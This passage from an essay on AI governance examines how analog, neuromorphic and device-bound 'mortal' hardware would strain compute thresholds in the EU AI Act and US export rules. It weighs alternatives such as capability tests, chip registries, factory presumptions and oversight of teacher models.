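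This number changes with the reading speed. Reading four times as fast doubles the noise, which removes one bit of precision. The score, which is speed multiplied by bit length, then rises from 6.6 to 4 × 5.6 ≈ 22.6. At 16 times the speed it is 74. The crossbar's score rises as its answers get worse, and its "theoretical peak" is at a speed where the answers are useless. On digital chips, halving the bit length typically doubles the speed, so the score stays about the same whichever precision the maker quotes.

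Unlike a crossbar, the vibrating metal plate that Wright and colleagues trained to recognise digits performs no recognisable multiplications. One could count the updates in a simulation of the plate, but the total depends on how fine the simulation is. A grid of 10,000 points followed for 10,000 time steps takes 100 million updates, and halving the grid spacing and the time step raises that to 800 million for the same plate. One could instead count the operations in a digital program that does the task equally well. For the plate, that program is a simple linear classifier, which needs 7,840 multiplications for an image of 784 pixels and ten possible digits.

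The EU threshold has the same problem. The Act, as quoted by Pinsent Masons, defines a floating-point operation as one on numbers that computers typically represent with "fixed precision". Read literally, this excludes multiplication done with voltages and conductances, so for a model trained on a crossbar, only the operations in the digital computer that assists it would count.

Counting equivalent operations would err in the other direction. Suppose a device with a trillion weights learns by perturbation and needs 200 forward runs for every token, at two operations per weight and run. It would reach 10²⁵ operations after 25 billion tokens, less than a sixtieth of the tokens an ordinary model of that size could train on before crossing the threshold. The law would then presume that the device had high-impact capabilities, even though it had been trained on very little data.

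### Effects on control

Sastry and colleagues write that compute governance works best when a capability takes a lot of computation, when computation is expensive, and when using a lot of it requires a large data centre. Cheap analog devices would remove the second and third conditions.

Many proposals depend on the third. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which proposes building rule-checking devices into AI chips, argues that training across a large number of home computers is unlikely ever to be feasible, so governments can concentrate on data centres. But a mortal device that learned by itself at home wouldn't need to be connected to others. In-situ training has so far worked only on small networks, so governments have reason to follow the technology but not yet to abandon controls on data centres.

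Hardware controls could speed up the shift to alternative hardware. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that further restrictions on hardware would give rival countries more incentive to develop an alternative computing ecosystem. A country that cannot buy advanced lithography machines has a particular reason to fund chips that older factories can make. It would probably try digital chips first, because they already run the models it wants.

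A common objection to compute governance is that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for any given capability every year. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* replies that whoever has the most computing power will stay ahead and can use the lead to build defences. The same reply applies to cheaper hardware, but it is somewhat weaker for mortal hardware, because a large fleet is less of an advantage when its devices can't easily merge what they learn. A lead also helps only against dangers for which a defence exists.

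Other effects would make control easier. Sastry and colleagues think governments must regulate the development of models as well as their use, partly because nobody can find all the copies of a digital model. With a mortal model, a factory's production records would give an upper limit on the number of instances, which no developer can give for a digital model after publishing its weights.

Device-bound AI might still require a large digital training run. If engineers train a base model digitally and fine-tune it on each chip, or train each chip to reproduce a digital teacher model's answers, someone has to run thousands of processors for weeks. Existing compute thresholds apply to that run unchanged. But if the teacher is an open-weight model that has already been released, no new run is needed. Oversight of large runs could therefore delay only capabilities that no open-weight model has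 yet.

Mortal devices would also raise the question of what counts as one model, which digital models never have. Suppose a factory trains 1,000 devices, each with a trillion weights, on 500 billion tokens apiece. At six operations per weight and token, each device takes 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and together they take 3 × 10²⁷. No device reaches the EU threshold if each is a separate model, but the product line exceeds it 300-fold if it counts as one. Article 51 refers to the cumulative computation used for a model's training, which is clear enough when copies need no training of their own but less clear when each device must be trained separately.

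### Research on alternative hardware

Governance researchers have written little about analog and device-bound hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce rules through chips, lists as a limitation that it doesn't systematically address neuromorphic, quantum or optical computing. It refers to *Governance at the Edge of Architecture* (Kashif, Hameed and Iqbal, 2026) for the governance of neuromorphic chips.

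Kashif and colleagues argue that current rules assume that more operations mean more capability, that auditors can inspect fixed weights, and that training ends before use begins. Many neuromorphic chips compute only when a signal arrives and keep learning while in use, so all three assumptions may fail for them. They warn that export controls based on computing thresholds might miss these chips entirely.

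Its main evidence is NorthPole, an IBM chip that keeps its weights next to its arithmetic units. Running a language model with 3 billion weights, NorthPole produced about 73 times as many tokens per second per watt as an H100. Kashif and colleagues conclude that measures based on operations don't capture such gains. The comparison favors NorthPole, which handled 28 requests at a time while the H100 handled one. More importantly, NorthPole stored the weights as 4-bit digital numbers, so its operations are easy to count. Sixteen cards produced 28,356 tokens per second, which takes about 85 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, or 5.3 trillion per card. In the units of the export formula, each card's actual throughput was about 43, though its theoretical peak would be higher. The result shows that a chip with a low score can be useful, but not that the score can't be calculated.

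The argument about learning in service is better, because a certificate for a device means little if the device has since changed. Kashif and colleagues propose publishing a weight-change ratio, the fraction of weights that a learning rule has altered in a given period. If a device alters 2,000 of its million weights, the ratio is 0.002. A sudden rise would prompt a new inspection, without anyone having to export the weights. On analog hardware, though, drift also changes weights, and the ratio would not count those changes. A small ratio doesn't prove safety either, because changing a few critical weights can greatly affect the device's behavior.

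Another proposal is for makers to publish the energy used per answer. Intel's Loihi 2 chip needs about 0.0025 millijoules to classify a handwritten digit, compared with 10 to 30 millijoules on a graphics processor of similar accuracy. Such figures are useful for comparing efficiency, but this gap of at least 4,000-fold doesn't correspond to any difference in capability or risk, because both chips recognise the same digits.

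Neither the survey's list of gaps nor the proposals by Kashif and colleagues deals with device-bound weights, which fail on another chip. Kashif and colleagues focus on the separate problem of weights that auditors can't read or that keep changing.

Stricter regimes would have to decide how to treat analog research. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes prohibiting new training above 10²⁴ operations and monitoring training from 10²². The agreement would track chips through their concentrated supply chain and restrict research that endangers verification. That restriction might well cover work on capable AI hardware that any ordinary factory could make. Governments would then give up possible energy savings to prevent a loss of control that may never happen.

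### Possible replacements

Regulators can avoid counting operations by testing what a model can do, which the AI Act already allows. Article 51 also covers models that show high-impact capabilities in evaluations, and the European Commission can designate a model by its own decision. Its criteria, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, include the number of parameters and the size of the data set. They also allow regulators to estimate computation from the cost, duration or energy use of training. Energy use would be a poor measure of computation on an efficient analog device, but regulators can count the adjustable settings and measure the amount of training data even for a vibrating plate.

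One drawback of tests is that nobody can test a device until it has learned something, whereas a developer can work out the computation for a training run before it starts. Pinsent Masons notes that the Act expects developers to know in advance when they will cross the threshold. A test of one mortal device would also be weaker evidence about the rest.

Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips. A registry of mortal hardware would also list models, since each device holds its own. An inspector could identify a device by its fixed manufacturing deviations, which chip-bound keys also rely on. Registration could sensibly depend on the number of adjustable components, which the manufacturer knows and which doesn't vary with speed or noise. This criterion would include large devices that have learned nothing, but that would be better than missing a capable one. Registering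 every household appliance would be expensive and intrusive, and Sastry and colleagues advise governments to leave consumer hardware out of compute governance. A registry would therefore suit only large machines.

Chip factories are easier to supervise than chip buyers. A US rule from January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) requires contract chip makers to presume that any logic chip made with 16/14-nanometre technology or finer is a controlled data-centre chip. An approved designer can overturn the presumption by vouching for the chip's performance. The chip maker or an approved packaging company can also overturn it by certifying that the chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. An analog chip with two transistors per weight could hold almost 15 billion weights within that limit, so 12 such chips would be enough to hold GPT-3's weights. The presumption does not cover chips made with older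 technology. Extending it to them would also affect the makers of chips for cars and washing machines, unless the rule applied only to dense arrays of adjustable components.

Controlling materials looks much less promising, because a smuggler could carry enough in a coat pocket. If each chip needs a layer of phase-change alloy 50 nanometres thick over one square centimetre, it uses about 30 micrograms. A kilogram would then supply more than 30 million chips, not counting waste.

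Oversight of teacher models needs the fewest new rules. The teacher is probably a large digital model in a data centre, where operations are easy to count and compute thresholds already apply. A regulator could require its developer to report when it records answers on the scale needed to teach new devices. This requirement wouldn't cover published teachers, devices that teach one another, or devices that learn from their own experience. But as long as mortal hardware depends on digital training, the requirement would cover the most capable models, so it makes sense to start there and add capability tests for the devices themselves.

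Registration and factory rules can wait until someone demonstrates a large analog model, because only then will regulators know which components to count. Sastry and colleagues recommend reviewing thresholds and lists of controlled technology at least once a year. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's thresholds when hardware becomes more efficient. The US has already rewritten its criteria once, when the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced part of entry 3A090.
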